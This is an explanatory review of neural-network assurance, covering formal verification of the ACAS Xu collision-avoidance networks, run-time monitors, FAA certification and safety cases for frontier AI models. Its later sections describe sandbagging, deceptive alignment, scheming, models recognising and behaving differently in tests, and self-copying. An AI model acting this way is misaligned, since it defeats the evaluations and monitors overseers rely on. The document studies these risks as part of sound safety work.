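The first set of small networks had 25% more near collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty in the table that made the scores jump, and small networks reproduce such jumps badly. The team removed the penalty from the training data and had ordinary code add it back afterwards. The final networks did slightly better than the table, probably because they interpolate smoothly between its entries.

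Averages over many encounters can still hide errors in the situations that matter most. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the public networks with ACAS Xu's tables entry by entry. The networks matched at least 92% of the "clear of conflict" entries, but only 57% to 70% of the entries for turns. These figures probably overstate the danger, because a weak left turn in place of a strong one counts as a mismatch. The networks may also have learned from a different version of the tables, since the tables in this comparison are larger than the one Julian and colleagues describe. ACAS Xu relies on tables in operation, and the networks have mainly served as a test case for proof methods.

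### How Reluplex proves a property

Simulation checks only the encounters that someone simulates. *Reluplex* (2017) presented a program that can determine whether a network has a given property for every input in a range. Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. The third is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone.

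To write this in symbols, let *ρ* be the distance in feet, *θ* the direction of the intruder and *ψ* its relative heading (both in radians), and *v* and *w* the speeds of the drone and the intruder in feet per second. In these networks the lowest score marks the best advisory. The property is

1500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06, *ψ* ≥ 3.10, *v* ≥ 980, *w* ≥ 960 ⇒ *s*(clear) > min *s*(turn)

where *s* is the score and the minimum is over the four turns. Some turn must therefore always score better than "clear of conflict".

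Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property:

1. It takes the conditions on the inputs and adds the opposite of the desired result, here that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.
2. It writes the network as a set of equations. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. This rule is called a ReLU, and it is the only part of the network that is not linear.
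3. It gives every unit a trial value and repairs the values that break a condition, using the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear problems. It may break the ReLU rule for a while and repair that later.
4. If it has to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem in two. In one half the unit passes on its sum, and in the other it gives zero.
5. If it finds values that satisfy every condition, they are a counterexample. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the property is proved.

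A toy network that outputs max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*) shows why splitting helps. Suppose the solver must prove that the output never exceeds 2 when *x* is between −2 and 2. Each unit can reach 2, so adding their maximums gives an upper limit of 4, which is too high to prove the property. After a split, the solver checks *x* ≥ 0 and *x* < 0 separately. In each case one unit gives zero, so the output is *x* or −*x*, and neither can exceed 2.

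With 300 units, splitting on every one would create 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by calculating the range of values each unit can take. If a unit's sum can't be negative under the current conditions, Reluplex doesn't need to split on it. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units often settled the rest.

### Ten days of computing

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
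|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly than the drone: never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 3 hours |
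| 5, 6, 9 and 10. A particular advisory in a particular region | 1 each | All proved | 5 to 50 hours each |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The finished runs took about ten days of computing in total. Simulations had already shown a mismatch between one network and the table, and the counterexample to property 8 confirmed it. The team planned to retrain that network.

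Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. The engineers had written a property they didn't need, and a solver could not have detected that mistake.

A proof can also cover less than its description suggests. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the drone only about 22 feet sideways. The proof rules out a false all-clear at the last moment, but a drone that had received no earlier warning could still crash. None of the ten properties states that a drone following the advisories will avoid a collision. The five networks that Boniol and colleagues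 tested had passed properties 3 and 4 despite their mismatches with the tables.

Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding errors small, but acknowledged that this does not strictly guarantee a correct answer.

### What solvers can handle in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition tracks progress in neural network verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 30 sets. Three of those tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

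The table gives some results for α,β-CROWN, which won.

| Network | Weights | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Collins Aerospace's estimator of how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers trained to resist small changes | Not listed | 38 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
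| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGG-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, but some of its verification problems allow only one pixel to change, and transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. No tool proved any property of the traffic sign classifiers.

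The tools also make mistakes. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer and NeuralSAT gave 94. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, but the problem setters had removed most of the false properties, so the set is a poor test of whether a tool accepts false properties. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. Ladner and colleagues want solvers eventually to produce proofs that other software can check. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months by having the AI coding agent Claude Code write the program.

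Language models are much harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten pieces. A proof is feasible only for a set of texts that a rule can describe compactly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that most tools for large networks also give up completeness, so they may fail to prove a property that is true. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculated guaranteed limits for the attention operation in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. These limits hold for small changes around particular inputs, so they are far from a proof about what the model writes.

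### Proofs need a written property

Faster solvers help only when engineers can state precisely what to prove. This is unusually easy for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. An engineer can define "directly ahead" with two numbers, but nobody can define "a pedestrian is in the picture" as a condition on pixels. Researchers who verify image networks therefore usually prove that small changes to the pixels don't change the network's answer, which can be true even if the network misses the pedestrian every time.

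*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) likewise says that if we could define correctness exactly, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore." ACAS Xu is an exception, because its designers had a full table of correct answers and wanted a network only to save memory.

Software can suggest properties to prove. Brat's talk on NASA's research, in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, describes a tool called Prophecy that looks for rules a network seems to follow, such as a region of inputs that all lead to the same output, and then tries to prove them. An engineer still has to decide whether each rule is desirable, because Prophecy could correctly prove a harmful one, such as that a network always misses people in dark coats.

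### Run-time assurance

When engineers can't prove enough about a network in advance, they can limit the harm it does in operation. In run-time assurance, the network controls the aircraft while a simple monitor checks for danger. If the aircraft gets too close to a limit, the monitor switches control to a simple backup. Engineers assure the monitor, the switch and the backup by ordinary methods, so the safety argument depends much less on the network.

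Suppose a delivery drone must stay out of a restricted zone. It flies at 20 metres per second, and the backup needs up to 50 metres to turn it round. The monitor checks its position twice a second, so the drone can travel 10 metres between checks, and the measured position may be wrong by 5 metres. If the monitor hands control to the backup as soon as the measured distance to the zone falls below 65 metres, the drone stays out whatever the network does.

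That guarantee depends on the turning distance and the margin. A strong tailwind might stretch the turn to 70 metres and carry the drone into the zone. A wider margin would allow for this, but the backup would then interrupt more flights that were in no danger. The monitor also has to measure the danger, which is easy for a boundary on a map but not for the pedestrians in end-to-end driving.

Finding a backup is also a problem, because an aircraft on a collision course has no action that is always safe, whereas a small drone can often hover or land. The obvious trusted backup for ACAS Xu is the original table, but the network exists because that table is too big. Boniol and colleagues describe a compromise called a safety net, which keeps the parts of the table where the network is unreliable and uses them instead of the network. Engineers can find these parts before flight because they know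 the table's answer for every entry. But storing them uses up some of the memory that the network saved and complicates the system.

Boniol and colleagues prefer to compress the whole table exactly, using a diagram that stores repeated patterns only once. The diagram makes no approximation errors, so it needs no backup for them. Where engineers already have a complete table of answers, this seems a better solution than a network with a monitor. It wouldn't work for a camera, because nobody has such a table for images.

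NASA's research plans treat monitoring and response as separate abilities. Brat presents a four-level scale that rates how well safety functions monitor, assess and mitigate a danger. At the first level, the function alerts a person but cannot mitigate the danger. Mitigation is one step lower than monitoring and assessment until the last level, full autonomy. Drones may therefore be able to detect problems well before engineers can trust them to respond without a person.

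### Why Collins began with a cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude for an aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that a compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs a lot of computing. As with ACAS Xu, engineers presumably had a conventional calculation to compare the network with.

Collins deliberately chose a function that could do little harm. The function only makes recommendations, and the pilot decides whether to follow them. It therefore has design assurance level D, the lowest level for a function that has any effect on safety. Choosing it let Collins and the FAA work out what evidence a neural network needs without exposing flights to much risk.

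Level D also avoids one of the main difficulties, because DO-178C does not require structural coverage at that level. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work for a collision-avoidance network, which would need a much higher level.

### What Collins submitted and what the FAA agreed

The FAA handles novel designs through issue papers, which record how an applicant and the agency will resolve a question that existing guidance doesn't settle. Collins began with a white paper that covered three subjects:

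- the design of the network, its intended use and its operational design domain;
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, including the tools and settings;
- test results on whether the trained network meets its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules. The FAA recorded this method of compliance in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, which applies to several of its technical standard orders (minimum performance standards for aircraft equipment). Being only one part of a larger piece of software did not reduce the assurance required of the network.

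Bezzecchi and colleagues call the project a "pathfinder" and say it demonstrates that existing processes can certify new machine learning algorithms. That is a strong conclusion to draw from what they report, because they give no error rates, test sizes or pass marks that would let outsiders judge how demanding the evidence was. Agreement on a method of compliance also falls short of approval, since the company still has to produce the evidence and the FAA has to accept it. They don't say whether the adviser has entered service.

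### The FAA roadmap of 2024

The adviser fits the approach in the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. EASA began with general guidance, whereas the FAA wants to learn from individual projects before writing broader standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the roadmap's seven principles, the first of which is to keep existing aviation processes unless they are clearly inadequate. This is why Collins used the ordinary issue paper process.

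The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which is trained before deployment and then stays unchanged, from learning AI, which keeps adapting in operation. The FAA will at first approve only learned AI. If the cruise-level adviser kept learning from each flight, two aircraft with different routes would end up with different advisers.

The FAA plans to approve machine learning in steps, starting with narrow functions of low criticality, such as level D advice, and allowing more as evidence accumulates. It also sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as lower-risk ways to gain experience. But a good record of advising on cruise levels shows little about how to assure a network that steers, so each step helps only if it tests a method that the next one needs.

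The FAA also warns against personifying AI. Responsibility stays with the people who design and develop the system. If the adviser recommends a poor altitude, investigators should look for the faulty requirement, missing data or inadequate test, and for the company responsible, rather than treat the network as a crew member. In its roadmap, the FAA expects applicants to trace AI decisions to requirements, which they can do for the adviser's recommendations but not for its individual weights.

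### Later FAA steps

The FAA also expects each applicant to write requirements based on the six measurable characteristics behind its objection to ED-324. These invented examples show what such requirements might look like for the cruise-level adviser.

| Characteristic | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Precision | The recommendation matches the original algorithm's in at least 99% of test cases |
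| Behaviour | The adviser gives no recommendation when the aircraft's weight or the weather is outside the stated range |
| Expected error | On new flights, poor recommendations add less than 0.5% to fuel use on average |
| Confidence | The adviser gives a margin of error, and the best altitude lies within it 95% of the time |
| Sensitivity | A 1% change in the aircraft's weight changes the recommendation by at most one flight level |
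| Data completeness | The data cover every permitted combination of weight, altitude and temperature |

A solver like those used on ACAS Xu could probably prove that such a small network meets the sensitivity requirement. The other requirements depend on test data or on checks outside the network. The FAA's list does not specify how strict these limits should be, so the applicant and the agency still have to negotiate them.

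The FAA and EASA have also promised to use their existing safety agreement to reduce duplicate work on new technologies. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest joint trial projects, and want both agencies to publish more detailed papers on common uses of AI. Publication would help smaller companies in particular. Collins worked out its method of compliance directly with the FAA, and the test limits in that agreement are not public, so other applicants can learn little from it.

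## The safety case carried over to frontier models

Researchers on frontier AI have borrowed the safety case more directly than any other method used by car and aircraft engineers. Two papers introduced it to the field in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a way for developers to justify releasing an advanced model, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explained how companies and regulators might use it. To support the method, Clymer and colleagues pointed to six British industries that use safety cases, and Buhl and colleagues pointed to nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars.

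### What the borrowers kept and what they changed

Clymer and colleagues modelled their procedure on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part of a machine can fail and trace the consequences. The developer first describes everything it wants to deploy, including the models, the software around them and the people who check their outputs. It names the outcomes it must prevent, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. Then it divides the system into subsystems and assesses the risk from each one alone, then the risk from their interactions.

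An engineer would recognise those steps, but the arguments that fill them are new. Clymer and colleagues sort them into four kinds, which developers would need roughly in this order as models improve:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: it could, but restrictions around it prevent this.
- Trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
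- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges that it is safe.

In 2024, the main argument available for the safety of frontier models was that they lacked the ability to cause harm, which nobody argues about cars. Buhl and colleagues expected this argument to stop working as models gained dangerous abilities, and wrote that the alternative arguments lacked well-established methods.

The largest change is to the setting, which a safety case normally specifies. Buhl and colleagues keep the idea of an "operational context" but let it include a release in which anyone with a free account can use the model for almost anything. A robotaxi's operational design domain lists roads and weather, while their sample case mostly limits how much the model may improve. It allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and supporting software, and for some further training. Once the model has improved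 beyond that, the developer must write a new case.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) started a research programme on safety cases for frontier models in 2024. It took its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard, as UL 4600 does. AISI planned "sketches", which set out the argument for one safety method in detail, even where the writers must guess the results of future experiments. Its partners included two frontier developers and the non-profit groups Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

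AISI has also used safety cases to organise research. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how AISI's alignment team breaks a broad safety claim into smaller problems that different people can work on in parallel. This seems a good use even if no complete case ever results. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote for AISI in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (2025) that nobody yet knew how to argue robustly that a frontier system is safe, so full and correct safety cases were out of reach.

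### An argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks

The most detailed early example came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. They drew directly on vehicle assurance, crediting *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, written mainly for self-driving vehicles, with influencing their structure. They also thank its lead author, Robin Bloomfield, for comments.

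Their notation has three parts: claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Simplified, the case runs from the general to the testable:

1. Releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.
2. Neither known kinds of attack nor new kinds create such a risk.
3. Among known kinds, the model does not enable even the easiest harmful scenarios. For example, it cannot raise a technical person without security skills to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at attacking critical national infrastructure.
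4. The model stays below a set score on two groups of practice problems, one on finding weaknesses in software and one on exploiting them.
5. The problems and the pass marks are good predictors of what would happen in a real attack.
6. The testers drew out the model's full ability.

The easiest scenarios come first because a model that fails at those will probably fail at harder ones. This shortcut is reasonable, but language models have uneven abilities, so one might fail a beginner's exercise and still be useful to an expert.

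Claim 6 is hard to support. Testers may not try hard enough to draw out the model's full ability, so Goemans and colleagues want them to refine their prompts, give the model tools and train it further on examples of tasks done successfully. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The extra training should expose this too, but it can fail if the examples are poor, and a hostile government may have better examples than the testers do.

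Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit on risk because they think nobody can yet reliably measure a frontier model against one. The two founding papers support this view, since their example limits differ by a factor of 10,000 for a deployment lasting a year. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during a deployment as an example of an acceptable limit, while Buhl and colleagues use one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

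Test scores can't close that gap. Suppose a model solves none of 40 practice problems. Even if the problems were a fair sample of real targets, the model's success rate on those targets could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who attacked 50 independent targets would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The inability argument therefore needs a wide margin, such as failure on much easier problems as well.

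Goemans and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty may be completeness, since a developer can always ask whether it has found every relevant scenario. ISO 21448 faces the same problem with hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of. Models have also improved so much since November 2024 that developers could probably no longer make the template's argument about the best of them.

### Upstream and downstream safety

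Safety engineers at the University of York, where AMLAS originated, responded in two papers. The first, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), named the two ways of working. Downstream safety concerns a system in its setting. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home must limit its force when it touches frail people, while in a factory the main protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near. Upstream safety concerns what a general model can do, whatever anyone later uses it for.

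| | Downstream | Upstream |
|---|---|---|
| Where analysts look for risk | Hazards in a particular use, and the chains of failure that lead to them | The model's capabilities, and their possible effect on society |
| Main source of confidence | Analysis of causes during design, then testing | Tests and attempted attacks on the trained model, then corrections |
| Main protection | Backups that fail in different ways, and very carefully built critical parts | Further training, filters on inputs and monitoring |

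Car engineers can already assess a part before they know where it will go. ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues compare assessing one to testing a general model. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that a car maker might fit at each wheel, on the rear axle and at each front wheel, or only at the rear. Analysing every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more uses than the motor's handful of arrangements, too many for anyone to list.

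McDermid and colleagues particularly doubt two of the four arguments, inability and deference. They question how strong an inability argument could be without a full understanding of the model, and they consider such understanding unrealistic. Deference worries them more, because an AI adviser trained on the same data as the model it judges may share its faults. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and it is why they avoid backing up one sensor with an identical one. McDermid and colleagues also liken deference to the halting problem, where it has been proved that no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop. The comparison goes too far, because the proof rules out only a perfect general judge, human or machine. An adviser could still be right about a particular model often enough to be useful.

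McDermid and colleagues also want to connect the two approaches. Engineers often find hazards with a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which they ask what would happen if each function of a system were missing, unwanted, excessive or wrong. Alignment researchers have their own list of general faults, such as reward hacking and distributional shift (conditions that differ from those in training). An engineer could use these as prompts in the same way. For a self-driving car trained in France, the engineer would ask whether German road signs differ in meaning or size, and whether the car would then detect them too late.

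McDermid and colleagues sketch a combined safety case with separate modules for ethics, the whole system, a model trained for one purpose, and a general-purpose model. Upstream tests would support the general-purpose module, and an engineer assessing a particular product would draw on the result. They leave how to convert a test score from that module into a failure rate in the others as a question for research.

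### Starting at release, and evidence without an argument

The second York paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), is much more critical. It argues that alignment researchers took the name and prestige of the safety case but left out much of the method. It adds that if nothing of substance carries over, the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to use them for AI. It also notes that none of the frontier work it surveyed had gone through formal peer review.

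Their main complaint is that frontier safety cases start too late. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. In frontier AI, the corresponding decisions include whether to remove dangerous material from the training data and whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people cannot read. A safety case that begins with the finished model can show only that testers found no problem.

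This complaint is fair to Clymer and colleagues, who say they focus on deployment decisions. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who describe a document that developers begin during design, use to choose safeguards, and keep updating after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that passage but call it brief. The worked examples support the complaint better than the theory does, since the cyber template starts from a trained model.

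A second complaint is that the cyber template gives evidence where it should give an argument. Its claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on three items: monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues treat this mainly as a breach of the notation, but the argument is also missing a step. The three items show that the developer would notice an attack and react, which supports the claim only if the developer can react before serious harm occurs. If an attack does its damage in a day and the developer needs three days to notice it, the claim is false even if all three items are in order. Goemans and colleagues list this objection and leave the answer to whoever writes the full case.

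Feakins and colleagues also criticize the lack of a hazard analysis that continues through the system's life. They ask when a badly specified goal counts as a hazard. Clymer and colleagues count only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Under that definition, the same fault might be a grave hazard in one product and no hazard in another, so somebody has to decide which it is. A safety engineer would record the fault early, try to eliminate it, reduce its likelihood or severity if that failed, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk.

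Some of Feakins and colleagues' smaller complaints are weaker. Clymer and colleagues had suggested that outside experts write a "risk case" against release, so that regulators hear both sides. Feakins and colleagues reply that the British defence ministry reviewed and rejected risk cases. But McDermid and colleagues had written that this kind of debate might have "considerable merit" for advanced AI, and Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both York papers. Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, but also recommend that frontier AI develop something like the car industry's integrity levels.

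### Deceptive alignment as a hazard

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their alternative with a short safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, the diagram format that AMLAS uses. The top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events. In the first, the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and testing because doing so serves some other aim, which it may pursue later.

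For each event, the argument covers three periods:

- Development: what the developers did in training to make the event less likely.
- Deployment: which tests and safeguards were in place at release.
- After deployment: how the developers would detect the event and respond.

Published research supplies the evidence at the bottom of the safety case. For the weapons hazard, Feakins and colleagues also describe the risk that remains after each measure. The training data contain relevant knowledge, and the developers cannot remove all of it. Training the model on human ratings of its answers makes it refuse many requests, but not all. Training it to reason about safety rules before it answers reduces the risk further. Training on human ratings can also make a model more inclined to flatter its users, so someone at the company has to explicitly accept that side effect. This analysis is clearly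 better than a list of test scores, because a reviewer can see which measure is meant to address which weakness.

The format works less well for deceptive alignment, whose definition Feakins and colleagues say is less certain. They cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who used this kind of training to reduce scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims of its own) from over 10% of test cases to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. However, the percentage of test cases that show scheming doesn't measure the probability of harm, and a deceptive model would try to pass the tests.

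A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose reviewers initially think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and an honest model passes the tests 99% of the time.

| Chance that a deceptive model passes | Reviewers' estimate that the model is deceptive, after a pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 9.6% |

If a deceptive model can usually recognise a test, reviewers learn almost nothing when it passes. Spreading the evidence over three periods doesn't necessarily help, because a model that deceives the testers before release may deceive the monitors afterwards. McDermid and colleagues warn about this common-mode failure in deference arguments. The safety case needs at least some evidence that the model cannot influence, such as a record of its training data. Feakins and colleagues are right to ask for evidence from development, and this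 may be the best reason to do so, although they don't mention it.

### Doubts among alignment researchers

Some alignment researchers reject the safety case for other reasons. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in a 2025 blog post, *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, that writing one would have bad "epistemic effects" because it requires researchers to argue that their model is safe. He also expects that if AI advances quickly, companies will be unable to make strong safety cases and will carry on anyway. He would rather they published what they know about the risks.

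Feakins and colleagues answer that Greenblatt has rediscovered an old worry about safety cases as paperwork, and that a proper safety case consists of evidence about risk, collected throughout development. Their answer deals with sloppy practice but not with his point about motives, because a company that needs a finished case to release a product still wants the case to succeed, however early it began. Their answer also doesn't address what a company should publish when it cannot make the case and releases the model anyway. A risk report is more useful then, since the company can state in it that the risk is high.

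A test of this dispute came in 2026, when outside reviewers examined a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and John Rushby that makes writers look for reasons to doubt each claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports substantial new concerns that affected how far the case applied and whether anyone could base a decision on it. Greenblatt could cite this as proof that developers overlook flaws in their own arguments. But the reviewers found these flaws in an argument that the company had written out and published, and a table of test scores alone would have given them much less to check.

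### Which criticisms depend on a bounded use

Several of the York criticisms apply to any system. A developer doesn't need to know what customers will do with a model to begin the safety argument before training, explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim, check whether two safeguards share a weakness, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk. Nor does it need to know this to address its own safety culture. AISI agrees that a full safety case would have to cover safety culture, although Feakins and colleagues read a later AISI paper as confining such arguments to weak systems.

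Other parts of the method do require the system's use to be bounded. The worked example in ISO 21448 relies on the chances of exposure, failed control and injury. For a general-purpose model, those chances differ between a student's essay and a hospital's dosing software, and the developer may never learn which one a customer is writing. McDermid and colleagues observe that attempts to talk models out of their safety rules succeeded in tens of percent of tests, whereas safety engineers might aim for one failure in a million. They add that whether this is acceptable depends on the context, which upstream tests mostly leave out. A model developer therefore cannot list every hazard, as a robotaxi company can fairly be asked to do.

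Some dangers are present wherever a model is used. If thieves copy its weights, or it acquires resources to run more copies of itself, the harm depends little on how the customer intended to use the model. McDermid and colleagues compare these dangers to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. Aircraft engineers analyse such events separately because they can defeat many protections together. Model developers could analyse these dangers separately too, without first listing every use.

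Research priorities may be moving in this direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international agenda, lists system safety assessment and downstream impact assessment alongside evaluations and the risk of losing control. According to Feakins and colleagues, the 2025 edition relied on Clymer and Buhl for its definition of a safety case.

### A robot maker that needs a safety case from its supplier

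Both approaches apply when a company builds a frontier model into a product with known hazards. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A company whose robots work beside people wants a frontier coding agent to write some of the robots' software, and has to consider that the agent might be scheming. The company can analyse its robots, but it did not train the agent and has limited means of finding out how the agent behaves.

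The company needs what Barrett and colleagues call a component safety case, in which the model's developer argues for specific properties that a customer can build on. Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers do not currently provide such documents for customers to use. Google DeepMind's published case served as a stand-in. A carmaker that buys a language model is in much the same position under ISO/PAS 8800.

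Even a good safety case might not help if nobody has understood it. Barrett and colleagues warn that companies now work under great time pressure and use AI to write safety documents, which can read coherently even if nobody at the company understands the argument. They want the person who approves a release to state in writing what they do and don't understand, and to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. Barrett and colleagues have devised tests for these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone.

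## What these methods assume that frontier alignment does not

The methods for cars and aircraft rely on conditions that frontier models mostly do not meet. Ordinary products such as factory robots mostly meet them, so engineers seldom had to defend these assumptions.

| Assumption | In vehicle and aircraft assurance | Where a case departs from it | For frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated function | AMLAS starts from requirements such as finding pedestrians at a crossing | In reinforcement learning, a reward stands in for part of the function | Users choose the task |
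| Bounded conditions | UL 4600 and EASA judge evidence against a stated domain | UL 4600 also wants a plan for leaving the domain, as in sudden snow | Anyone may use the model for almost anything |
| Model fixed at release | EASA and the FAA approve frozen models first | ISO/PAS 8800 allows retraining, followed by a new approval | Weights usually stay fixed between versions, but prompts and tools change what the model can do |
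| Mainly physical harm | ISO 21448 counts injuries to people | EASA also requires an ethics assessment | Cyberattacks, help with weapons, loss of control |
| An identifiable body answers for the product | The carmaker, or the company applying for approval | EASA has not settled this for advanced automation | Developer, customer and user each control a part |
| Errors don't depend on being tested | Every calculation of test hours relies on this | None | Some models recognise tests and behave differently in them |

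The fields differ least over whether the model is fixed, since frontier developers also test a set of weights before they release it. They differ more over whether its domain of use is defined. EASA defines an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain for the learned component. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed defining domains for general-purpose models too, because they have so many possible applications that their risks are otherwise impossible to assess. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise patients' notes could define its domain, but a company that sells the same model to everybody would have to define thousands.

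EASA has moved cautiously where a system's intended function is harder to specify. In its 2024 guidance, it accepted unsupervised learning, which uses examples without right answers, only at assurance level D, and it deferred reinforcement learning. The 2026 proposal covers reinforcement learning, so aviation regulators now also face the alignment problem of rewards that leave out part of what designers want.

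Advanced automation makes it less clear who is accountable for a system. Up to level 2 the human user stays accountable, but EASA wrote in 2024 that the transfer of authority at level 3 would need separate thought. Its September 2026 paper still lists who remains responsible among its suggested questions for regulators. Aviation at least has a company that applied for the approval, whereas responsibility is harder to assign when a customer connects a frontier model to tools that its developer has never seen.

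### Models that recognise tests

A company can deal with several of these differences by narrowing how it uses a model. The last one remains, because a model with a single job may still respond differently when someone tests it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, such as coding sessions and public chats. Twelve models read the records and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat that company's older ones.

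These scores measure what models can detect when asked, which is probably more than they detect unprompted. The scores also depend partly on writing style. About 11% of the variation in ratings of real use came from which model produced the record, though this should have made no difference.

Models' outputs sometimes mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that this happens significantly more with its Sonnet 5 model than with earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that such awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the American level in a few months. A model may detect a test even when its output doesn't mention it, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between tests and real use in every model it examined. The paper also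 describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs mentioned testing often enough to make the results unreliable.

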